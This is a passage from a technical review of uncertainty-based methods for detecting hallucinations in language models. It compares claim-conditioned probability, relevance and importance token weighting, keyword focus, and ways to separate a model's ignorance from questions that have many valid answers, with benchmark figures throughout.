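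CCP's performance also varies by language. Dentan and colleagues found that it worked better in English than in French, German or Spanish, which they attribute to entailment models trained mainly on English. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) measured how far the text flagged by CCP overlapped with labelled errors in 14 languages, and the overlap was higher in Finnish (53%) than in English (46%). In Persian it was 22%.

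### The cost of the entailment model

Estimates of how much time CCP adds differ widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured a 3% to 8% increase in running time, excluding the time needed to split the text into claims. On *MUCH*, CCP took 124% as long as generating the answers. Cao and colleagues' timings for Natural Questions imply 62% to 133%, compared with less than 3% for token clustering.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Two tokens that contradict each other, such as "699" and "499" in a price, can often fill the same place in a sentence, so they tend to have the same neighbours. The method lists each token's most frequent neighbours, usually three to five, and treats a large overlap as a sign of contradiction. It then applies the same kind of calculation as kernel language entropy to the candidate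 tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

In a check of 100 synonym pairs, signs of contradiction were much weaker than for other pairs of related words. The check matters because synonyms can also stand in the same place, which might seem to defeat the method.

CCP still had the highest AUROC in their tests, but at strict thresholds that catch no more than 20% of errors, the Wikipedia method had an average precision of 78%, compared with 69% for CCP. The Wikipedia method added 5.6% to the running time and needed no graphics processor. The researchers had picked its settings on the same 698 answers, but it kept its balance of accuracy and speed on 4,673 others. In the *MUCH* answer with the wrong dollar amount, the Wikipedia method singles out the price, while CCP also gives high scores to several of the eight correct claims, so asking an entailment model about synonyms evidently does not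 remove every false alarm.

### Where the assumptions fail

The score can depend on a single label. Strictly, "She studied art" does not entail "She studied painting", because she might have studied sculpture. If the entailment model labels "art" neutral, the score for "painting" falls from 0.81 to $0.40/0.55 = 0.73$. If the model labels it a contradiction, the score falls to 0.50.

The score also depends on which word the model wrote. If it had written "art", "painting" and "sculpture" would both entail it, and the score would be $0.75/0.80 = 0.94$. This difference is reasonable because the vaguer claim is more likely to be true.

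The entailment model judges a fragment that stops at the word in question. Fadeeva and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.66 by showing it only the earlier words that belong to the same claim. The AUROC was 0.64 with just the two words being compared. It was 0.59 with the whole sentence up to that point, because the shared context led the entailment model to find entailment too often. For *MUCH*, Dentan and colleagues instead supplied eight tokens on each side of the word. The words that follow can also mislead, because the language model wrote them to fit the original word. For example, replacing "painting" with "acting" in "painting under Matisse" produces a sentence that the language model would probably never have written.

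Setting the score of function words to 1 raised CCP's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66. But Fadeeva and colleagues took their list of function words from a standard software library, and it includes "not", "before" and "after". If a model splits its probability between "was convicted" and "was not convicted", CCP ignores the uncertainty at the word "not".

CCP can overstate a model's confidence when the meaning of an alternative token depends on the words that follow it. Suppose a model writes "He was born in Paris", and the probabilities for the last word were "Paris" 0.5, "the" 0.4 and "Lyon" 0.1. The fragment "He was born in the" neither entails nor contradicts the original, so CCP drops it and gives $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. If "the" would have led to "the Netherlands", the score should have been 0.5. Beam search completes words but not phrases, and Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that phrases might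 make better units.

CCP can be high even when its denominator is small. If "painting" had a probability of only 0.05 and every alternative were neutral, CCP would be $0.05/0.05 = 1$, and the monitor would report complete confidence in a claim based on one unlikely word.

CCP needs the probabilities of the most likely alternatives at every position. OpenAI's interface returned only five when Fadeeva and colleagues ran their tests, and the two OpenAI models had the lowest AUROCs. The sampled word may also be missing from the list. In that case, the implementation described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares the alternatives with the most likely token instead of the sampled word, so the score at that position measures confidence in something the model did not write.

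### Declaring the meanings in advance

Using whole phrases avoids some of these problems. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), the user lists the possible meanings and the phrases that express each one before the test begins. The method uses the probabilities of complete phrases, so "the Netherlands" would count as one phrase.

In Dixon's example, a model assesses a patient:

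| Phrase | Probability | Declared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "urgent review" | 0.45 | Urgent |
| "immediate escalation" | 0.15 | Urgent |
| "routine follow-up" | 0.25 | Routine |
| "insufficient information" | 0.10 | Unsure |
| Anything else | 0.05 | None |

The probabilities of the urgent phrases add up to 0.60. A reworded prompt might give them 0.20 and 0.40 instead, which changes the most likely urgent phrase but not the total. Dixon then divides the three declared totals by their sum, 0.95, and reports the unmatched 0.05 separately.

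Keeping the unmatched share visible guards against the small-denominator problem. Let $m$ be a lower limit on the share of probability that the declared meanings cover, and let $e$ be the combined error from misassigned phrases and miscalculated probabilities. As long as $e$ is smaller than $m$, Dixon proves that the rescaled probabilities are off by at most

$$\frac{2e}{m}$$

in total, adding up the absolute errors over all meanings. With $e = 0.03$, the limit is 0.075 when the declared meanings cover 80% of the probability and 0.30 when they cover 20%. CCP performs the same kind of division but does not report how much probability it left out.

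Grouping phrases does not turn their probabilities into probabilities of being right, so Dixon adds a calibration step fitted on separate cases. In a controlled test, two small OpenAI models each answered 520 cases with one of three fixed codes, and Dixon could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. The entropy over the codes had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct probabilities before calibration, and a correlation of 0.74 afterward. Fixed codes leave practically no room for synonyms, so even perfect merging would not have fixed the initial mismatch.

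The calibrated results mostly changed little when the prompts were reworded. For the two models, 94% and 100% of paraphrased prompts gave results within a margin set in advance. Placing the evidence before the definitions reduced those figures to 71% and 81%.

Dixon's method suits decisions with a short list of outcomes, such as sorting patients by urgency. A biography contains too many kinds of claim for anyone to list all the meanings and phrases beforehand.

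## Does it help to weight or skip unimportant tokens?

To merge synonyms, a monitor must compare the word a model wrote with the words it might have written. A simpler remedy leaves the probabilities alone and changes how much each token counts. For token scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the monitor computes

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Equal weights of $1/n$ give the ordinary mean, and a weight of zero skips the token. The difficulty is deciding which tokens matter.

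### Deleting a token to measure its relevance

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, judge a token by how much the answer's meaning changes without it. Their method is SAR, one of the five scores in the HalluEntity comparison. For token $i$ of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the relevance is

$$R_i = 1 - g\big(x + y,\; x + y \text{ without token } i\big),$$

where $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 from a small language model. Dividing each relevance by the total gives the weights, which then multiply the tokens' surprisals.

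In one of their examples, a model must name the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". Only the first word answers the question. The table adds invented weights and surprisals, along with a wrong answer for comparison:

| Token | Weight | Surprisal in "density of an object" | Surprisal in "weight of an object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
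| "of" | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| "an" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "object" | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Equal weights** | | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| **Relevance weights** | | 0.30 | 1.32 |

With equal weights, the correct answer looks more suspicious because the model could easily have stopped after "density". Relevance weights reverse the order.

To see how much harmless tokens contribute to total surprisal, Duan and colleagues had OPT-13B answer each CoQA question ten times. They sorted the tokens into ten bands by relevance and added up each band's share of the surprisal. Most tokens had low relevance, and together they held most of the total. Their share may be large only because there are so many of them, so the result doesn't show that a typical low-relevance token has unusually high surprisal. Some low-relevance tokens are also parts of names, like "Santa" in "Santa Cruz".

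The remedy helped less than this finding might suggest. These are the mean AUROCs for four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, with five sampled answers per question:

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Summed surprisal, unweighted | 0.675 |
| Mean surprisal, equal weights | 0.644 |
| Surprisal with relevance weights | 0.678 |
| Similarity between answers, no token weights | 0.727 |
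| Similarity between answers and token weights | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |

Weighting tokens by relevance scored 0.034 higher than weighting them equally, but only 0.003 higher than the plain sum. The sum may have had an advantage because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer. This rule can mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong, and wordy answers also have high sums.

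Most of the improvement comes from comparing whole answers. For each sampled answer $y_j$, the sentence-level version computes

$$E_j = -\log\Big(P(y_j) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \neq j} g(y_j, y_k)\,P(y_k)\Big)$$

and averages the results. Duan and colleagues set $t = 0.001$, which multiplies the similarity term by 1,000. The score therefore depends far more on whether the other samples resemble an answer than on that answer's own probability. It is closer to a graded form of semantic entropy than to token weighting. Token weights added nothing to it on average, although they did help OPT-30B on CoQA, where each version alone scored 0.723 and the combination 0.748.

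### Why deletion is a poor test for "not"

Suppose a model writes "The drug is not safe for children" after giving "not" a probability of 0.55 and "safe" 0.45. The choice between those two words decides whether the sentence is true, so "not" should have a high weight.

A similarity model may give "not" a low relevance, because the sentence without it has the same topic and nearly the same words. Hoche and colleagues examined an ordinary sentence encoder that gave contradictory answers a mean similarity of 0.91. At that similarity, "not" would have a relevance of 0.09. If "drug", "safe" and "children" each had a relevance of 0.30 and the other three words had zero, "not" would get 0.09 of the total weight, compared with 0.14 if all seven words counted equally. Weighting would then hide part of the uncertainty that matters most. Duan and colleagues use a model that processes both sentences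 together, which may handle negation better.

A better similarity model would not help when the language model leaves out "not". If it writes "The drug is safe for children", the monitor has no "not" to delete. It can only delete "safe", which leaves "The drug is for children", and that may seem close to the original. Substituting the likely alternative, "not", would expose the contradiction. CCP makes such substitutions, but it doesn't score "not", which is on its standard list of function words.

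### Importance relative to the question

A word can matter to a sentence's meaning without helping to answer the question. If a model is asked which planet people call the Red Planet and answers "Mars is known as the Red Planet", deleting "Red" changes the meaning, but only "Mars" is new information.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, therefore measure importance with a model built to grade answers. The procedure is:

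1. Split the answer into phrases and hide one of them.
2. Give the grading model the question, the full answer as the reference and the answer with the gap. It returns a probability $o$ that the incomplete answer is correct.
3. Take $1 - o$ for every phrase and convert these values into importance scores that add up to 1.
4. Divide each phrase's importance equally among its tokens.

For a token with importance $u_i$ in an answer of $L$ tokens, the weight and the answer's score are

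$$w_i = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_i}{2}, \qquad \bar P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)^{\,w_i}.$$

The negative logarithm of $\bar P$ is a weighted sum of surprisals, as in SAR. Half of the weight is split equally among the tokens, so every token has some influence. The other half goes almost entirely to one phrase, because the conversion in step 3 gives a phrase about 22,000 times the importance of another whose $1-o$ is 0.1 lower. If "Mars" has all of the importance in the seven-token answer, its weight is 0.57 and each other token's is 0.07.

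Grading the answer once for each phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter network to find the phrases and estimate their importance in one pass. The network adds about 1.5% to the compute and memory of a 7-billion-parameter model.

They tested the weights on three question sets with five models. Averaged over the models, the AUROCs were:

| Question set | One answer, equal weights | One answer, MARS weights | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with MARS weights |
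|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Natural Questions | 0.673 | 0.696 | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| WebQA | 0.647 | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.697 |

The weights improved results for all 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.03 on average when scoring a single answer. They improved semantic entropy by only 0.007, probably because grouping answers by meaning had already removed much of the same harmless uncertainty. Bakman and colleagues say their scores need less compute and can compete with semantic entropy, but the single-answer version still did worse by 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

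On TriviaQA, about half of the gain from importance weighting comes from measuring importance by phrase instead of by token. For Llama 2 7B, the single-answer AUROC was 0.702 with equal weights, 0.725 with token-level importance and 0.751 with phrase-level importance. Bakman and colleagues use phrases because linked words such as "William" and "Shakespeare" should be judged together. When they gave all of a phrase's importance to its most predictable token, the AUROC fell to 0.699, slightly below the result with equal weights. They explain that once a model has written "Shake", the piece "-speare" is almost certain, so its probability adds little information.

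The weights helped little on medical answers, raising a medical model's single-answer AUROC from 0.624 to 0.629 on 415 questions that the researchers selected with doctors. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical explanations spread over several sentences, whereas a trivia answer usually has one decisive phrase.

### Weights from a factual-equivalence encoder

The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to recognise equivalent answers also provides token weights, without deleting anything. It turns each token into a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, averages the vectors and keeps only the direction of the average. A longer vector pulls that direction further, so its length indicates how much the token contributes to the answer's meaning:

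$$w_i = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{h}_j \rVert}.$$

The researchers checked whether the largest weight falls on the answer. They used 232 correct TriviaQA responses by Mistral 7B in which an accepted answer appeared exactly once. The largest weight fell inside that answer in 72% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a token picked at random. All of these responses were correct, so the test doesn't show whether the largest weight falls on the decisive words in a wrong response.

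Applied to token entropy, the weights raised the mean AUROC over six models from 0.640 to 0.678. The effect varied widely between question sets:

| Question set | Equal weights | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| WebQuestions | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.594 | 0.641 |
| AdVQA (images) | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.699 |

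The AUROC on HotpotQA fell for all three models tested on it. HotpotQA questions require a model to combine several facts. If a response also states the intermediate facts, uncertainty about them may signal that the final answer is wrong, and weights concentrated on the final answer would discard that signal. Hoche and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Another option is to learn the weights and the error detector together. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) does this with multiple-instance learning, in which only the whole answer has a label and the detector must learn which tokens account for it. The detector uses the model's internal representations, strengthened with uncertainty scores. Adding those scores steadily improved its performance up to a point. The detector needs labelled answers for training, and the experiments focused on question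 answering.

### Keywords and inherited doubt

The Focus method decides which tokens to score from their grammar, not from a measurement of meaning. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, use the software library spaCy to find names, dates and other nouns, and average the scores of those keywords alone. The basic score of a token is

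$$h_i = -\log p_i + e^{H_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the written token and $H_i$ is the entropy in nats. The second term is the effective number of choices, so three equally likely tokens contribute 3. It grows much faster than surprisal when a model has many options.

Zhang and colleagues then pass doubt forward from one keyword to later ones. In one of their examples, a biography wrongly places a gymnast at the 2012 Summer Olympics and later repeats the claim. The model is much more certain of "2012" the second time because it can copy the date. To correct for this, the method adds part of the earlier keywords' scores:

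$$\hat h_i = h_i + 0.9 \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,\hat h_j .$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of keyword $i$'s attention that goes to keyword $j$. Attention is the model's internal measure of how strongly it draws on earlier text. This step raised the score of a copied sentence in another biography from 1.36 to 53.53.

The rule can also raise the scores of later words that are correct. If every keyword has the same basic score $h$, the second gets $1.9h$ and later ones can approach $10h$. Raising later scores helps when errors cluster near the end of a sentence, as they do in *HalluEntity* (2025), where Focus had the highest AUROC of the five scores. *HalluEntity* recommends adjusting how much uncertainty a word inherits based on its position.

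The third part of the method reduces competition between different kinds of fact. After "Caquatto was born in", the year 1992 has a low probability partly because the model could have named a town. Zhang and colleagues insert the type of each name or date before it, so that 1992 competes mostly with other dates. CCP's denominator serves the same purpose. Finally, the method raises the probabilities of rare words.

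The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested them on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by a GPT-3 model, using probabilities from LLaMA 30B. The last column is the correlation between a whole biography's score and human judgments of its accuracy.

| Method | AUPRC, wrong sentences | AUPRC, correct sentences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.821 | 0.472 | 0.510 |
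| Keywords only | 0.830 | 0.458 | 0.561 |
| + inherited doubt | 0.867 | 0.549 | 0.591 |
| + entity types | 0.889 | 0.651 | 0.768 |
| + word rarity | 0.898 | 0.657 | 0.772 |

Skipping everything except keywords helped only a little and made correct sentences harder to identify. Adding entity types produced the largest gain in two of the three columns. Each part builds on the previous ones, so the order may affect these figures, but most of the method's success evidently does not come from ignoring unimportant words.

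Entity types also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues found that spaCy could mistake the television drama "The Great Ambition" for an organisation, and its categories don't cover foods or vehicles. A list of nouns and names also omits verbs, so a monitor that scores only keywords would miss a model's uncertainty between "approved" and "rejected".

### Reading only the first content token

The most extreme form of skipping keeps a single token. After skipping punctuation and template openings, Gabriel and Wang take the 100 most likely tokens at the next position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

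$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The result is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. For the three Bank of Canada verbs, with an entropy of 0.90 nats, it is about 0.8.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.839 for agreement in meaning among sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the scores were 0.764 and 0.748. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the methods as roughly equal, although theirs needs one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the first token already contains most of the information that sampling provides for these questions.

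The method works best when the first content token distinguishes one answer from another. If a model is uncertain which President Bush signed a law, it may give "George" nearly all of the probability, so the uncertainty appears only at the middle initial. The skipping rule also does not skip "The", so an answer beginning "The capital of Australia is" would be scored on its opening rather than on the city. Prompting the model for only the answer could reduce this risk.

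Gabriel and Wang tested only small models, on English questions with short answers and no supporting documents. They don't expect the score to catch errors a model makes with high confidence, and they warn that it may not work for long texts. A long text contains many facts, and the first token can reveal uncertainty about only one of them.

### When skipped tokens improve the score

Computer programs offer a cleaner test of skipping because comments have no effect on what a program does. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) scores a program by the mean of its five highest token entropies. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers computed this score separately for code and comments and averaged the AUROCs over four sets of Python problems:

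| Tokens scored | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.728 |
| Code only | 0.716 |
| Comments only | 0.375 |

An AUROC of 0.375 means that comments in correct programs tended to have higher entropy peaks than comments in wrong ones. Length could partly explain this, because a program with more comments has more chances of a high peak. Removing the comment tokens made the overall score slightly worse, even though their entropy alone predicted errors less well than guessing.

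An invented example with five programs shows how that can happen. To keep it simple, the monitor uses only the highest entropy in each program:

| Program | Highest entropy in code | Highest entropy in comments | Highest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Wrong, C | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Correct, D | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct, E | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

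Scoring by comment tokens alone ranks a wrong program above a correct one in only two of six pairs (AUROC 0.33). Scoring by code tokens alone does so in four (0.67). Using all tokens ranks every pair correctly, because the comments reveal the one error that the code tokens don't, and the comments' low entropies in B and C do no harm when the code already has a high peak. A group of tokens can therefore be unreliable by itself and still add useful information.

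*Code Is More Than Text* recommends keeping the comments, but the gain of 0.012 comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence that comments generally help. It is better evidence that removing them doesn't improve results much, even though comments are among the clearest examples of irrelevant tokens.

Keeping only the highest entropies skips tokens without having to judge their meaning. In a second test with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the mean of the top five had a higher AUROC than the mean of all tokens in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, by 0.04 to 0.16. The top-five mean was less dependable across models, with an average AUROC on the Python problems of 0.728 for Qwen3-14B, 0.673 for Devstral-Small and 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In ordinary prose, the highest entropies may also occur at sentence openings, so keeping only those tokens could retain the harmless ones and discard the factual ones.

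## How can ignorance be told apart from a choice among many good continuations?

Merging paraphrases cannot prevent false alarms on questions with several correct answers, such as the request for a desert animal. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) compares two questions about diabetes. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. Semantic entropy will be high on the second question even for a model that knows the subject well.

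Tomov and colleagues define ignorance by comparing the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with the true distribution of answers, $p^*$:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprisal from using $p$ when the true distribution is $p^*$. Suppose a model assigns three drugs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.90 nats. If the drugs are appropriate in those proportions, the epistemic term is zero. If only one drug is right and the model gave it 0.1, the epistemic term is 2.30 nats.

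The same argument works for any distribution over $K$ answers. The model's distribution may match the true one exactly, or the only right answer may be the one with the lowest model probability, which is at most $1/K$ and so gives a surprisal of at least $\log K$. No score computed from the model's answer distribution alone can distinguish these cases.

### Why semantic entropy predicts errors anyway

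Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, derive semantic entropy from Bayesian statistics. In the Bayesian view, the training data leave many different settings of a model's weights plausible. Let $w$ be the weights of the model in use, let $\tilde w$ range over the plausible alternatives, and let $p_w$ be the distribution over semantic clusters. Then

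$$\text{total uncertainty} = \underbrace{H(p_w)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde w})\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term equals semantic entropy. The epistemic term measures how much the model differs from its plausible alternatives, so drawing more samples from one fixed model cannot reveal it.

Suppose a model splits its probability between Paris and Lyon as someone's birthplace. The Bayesian formula takes the fixed model's probabilities as given and counts their spread as aleatoric, or random. That label is odd, since the question has one answer. Tomov and colleagues start from the true distribution instead, so they would count the same spread as ignorance.

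Their definition also explains why semantic entropy works on ordinary trivia questions. When only one answer is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic term is the surprisal of the right answer. High entropy then guarantees that the model is at least partly ignorant. With ten possible answers, for example, a distribution with an entropy of 1.5 nats cannot give any answer a probability above about 0.62, so the right answer has a surprisal of at least 0.48 nats.

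Low entropy gives a weaker assurance, which depends on how good the model is. Suppose the right answer's surprisal averages 0.3 nats over all questions, and half of the questions have an entropy below 0.2 nats. On each of those, the model gives one answer a probability of at least 95%. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a surprisal of at least 3.0 nats. Because the average is only 0.3, this can happen on at most a tenth of all questions, or a fifth of the low-entropy ones.

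Neither guarantee holds when several answers are right. A good model may then need high entropy to match the true distribution of answers, and low entropy may mean that the model assigns too little probability to some correct answers.

### Testing the scores on questions with several answers

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing question sets and estimated each answer's probability from how often Wikipedia mentions the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

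The table shows how often each score is higher for the question with the larger epistemic term. As with AUROC, 0.5 is what guessing would give. The ranges cover six models, except in the third row, which compares three models with one another, using either their base or their instruction-tuned versions.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
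| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores pointed the wrong way, with higher uncertainty going together with less ignorance.

These results overstate the problem for an error monitor because the target is agreement with Wikipedia's frequencies rather than correctness. Suppose a model answers the fire triangle question with "oxygen" 96% of the time and with each of the other two answers 2% of the time. Its epistemic term is 1.7 nats, but all three answers are correct, so a monitor should not flag any of them.

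Tasks that call for a random output show the same gap between a valid answer and a correct distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* reports results for GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten such tasks, including coin flips, die rolls and card picks. Both models always gave valid results, but their probabilities never matched the theoretical ones. Every sampled coin flip came up heads and every die roll was a 4. A fair die has an entropy of 1.79 nats, but GPT-4.1's had 0.19, or 0.31 when the prompt asked for a "fair" die. Low entropy is not a useful signal here, because "4" is a valid answer even though the model is a very poor source of random numbers.

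Scores used only to separate right answers from wrong ones also do worse when several answers are acceptable. *MAQA* (2024), the source of one of the question sets that Tomov and colleagues adapted, reports that AUROC falls much more on questions with several correct answers than on ambiguously worded ones. Its explanation is that most of the ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

### Predicting that a question is ambiguous

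A monitor could give less weight to high entropy on questions identified as ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after level 21. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong. Taking ambiguity into account lowered the estimate to nearly zero.

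The researchers train one error predictor for ambiguous questions, $E_a$, and one for unambiguous questions, $E_u$, then blend them according to the estimated probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous:

$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_u + \hat a\,E_a$$

They also tried human or model-written ambiguity labels in place of the estimate. These are the rejection scores for Qwen3-14B, using semantic entropy to predict errors:

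| Question set | Without ambiguity | With ambiguity labels | With estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |

The estimate beats the labels it was trained to predict, which is strange, particularly since its AUROC for ambiguity was only about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the estimate also carries information about errors, since its inputs include uncertainty scores. One result on TriviaQA fits this explanation: a weak uncertainty score rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimate but was 0.196 with the labels. The gains of 0.03 to 0.05 from the labels are therefore probably a better measure of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. When the researchers combined all six of their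 uncertainty scores, the estimate added only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA.

A question's ambiguity also doesn't prove that the model's answer is correct. Qwen3-14B was less accurate on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions (50%) than on its unambiguous ones (55%), even though any plausible answer counted as correct.

A monitor that looks only at a model's answers can misjudge whether a question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that knows the winner of only one league may name that team every time, which makes the question look clear. A model that knows none may guess widely, which makes even a clear question look ambiguous. The paper proposes measuring the spread over interpretations of the question instead. This would help when the championship is unnamed, but not with the diabetes drugs, where the question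 has one interpretation and several answers.

Other evidence suggests that ambiguity and ignorance leave different traces inside a model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to predict whether an answer is right. Training on ignorance that was induced artificially, for example by making a model unlearn facts, improved the probes in 11 of 12 settings. Training on 1,000 questions labelled for ambiguity improved them in only 8, and the probes' AUROC often fell sharply.

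### Perturbing the model's weights

The Bayesian formula calls for other plausible models, and researchers can imitate these by adding random noise to the model they have. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, add small random changes to the weights that control attention. They then compare the next-token distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ of $M$ altered copies, whose average is $\bar p$:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

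The epistemic part is the total entropy minus the copies' average entropy. Suppose one copy dates a bridge to 1932 with probability 0.9 and to 1923 with probability 0.1, and another copy reverses these probabilities. Averaging their predictions gives an even split, so the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Each copy's own entropy is only 0.33 nats, so 0.37 nats are epistemic. If both copies split evenly between "The" and "It" at the start of a sentence, the total is again 0.69 nats, but the epistemic part is zero.

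In practice the split made little difference. Zhang, Shi and colleagues added up each part over all the tokens of a mathematical solution and measured how well it separated right from wrong solutions. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Problem set | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.783 |
| MATH500 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.849 |

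If the epistemic part isolated ignorance, it should do clearly better than the aleatoric part. One likely reason it doesn't is that a small change to the weights moves probabilities most where no single token dominates. The epistemic part would then rise and fall with ordinary entropy.

It did much worse on factual text. With Qwen 2.5 3B, the researchers kept the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty and checked their factual claims. Precision was 62% when they selected by aleatoric uncertainty, 45% when they selected by epistemic uncertainty, and 52% when they kept every response.

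All three versions did better on MATH500 than a standard entropy score, which had an AUROC of 0.580. Some of that lead may come from summing token scores rather than from the noise. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, who added no noise, got a much higher AUROC for this model on MATH by summing token entropies instead of averaging them.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) applies noise to the token embeddings instead of the weights. Its example of harmless uncertainty is the word "At". A model wrote this word with a probability of only 0.252, perhaps because other openings were equally good.

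Separate models can also replace altered copies. *Uncovering Confident Failures* defines the epistemic part as how much more a model's answers resemble one another than they resemble those of other models of similar size. This can expose a wrong answer that one model repeats and the others don't share, but it has trouble when a question has several right answers. If three models each consistently name a different desert animal, they disagree completely, yet none is wrong. The ensemble that Tomov and colleagues tested, which was no better than guessing on MAQA\*, has the same weakness.

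### Using a larger model as the reference

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a proxy for the truth. When a small model's next-token prediction was uncertain, they labeled the uncertainty epistemic if the large model's prediction was confident and "aleatoric-like" if it was also uncertain. They then trained probes to predict this label from the small model's hidden state, so a monitor would need the large model only during training.

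Simple shortcuts could make such a probe look good, so the researchers took several precautions:

- The entropies of the two models rise and fall together, and a probe could succeed just by reading the small model's entropy. The researchers therefore trained separate probes on narrow bands, such as 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats), within which the correlation was negligible.
- Models are often unsure after a full stop. For each preceding token, the researchers kept equal numbers of examples with each label, so the probe could not rely on that token.
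- A large model may have memorised old text. For the LLaMA models, the researchers used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.

In the 2-to-3-bit band, the best threshold on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of just 0.54 for LLaMA 7B. Linear probes reached 0.94 with LLaMA 30B as the large model and 0.93 with LLaMA 65B. With Pythia models of 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, they reached 0.87.

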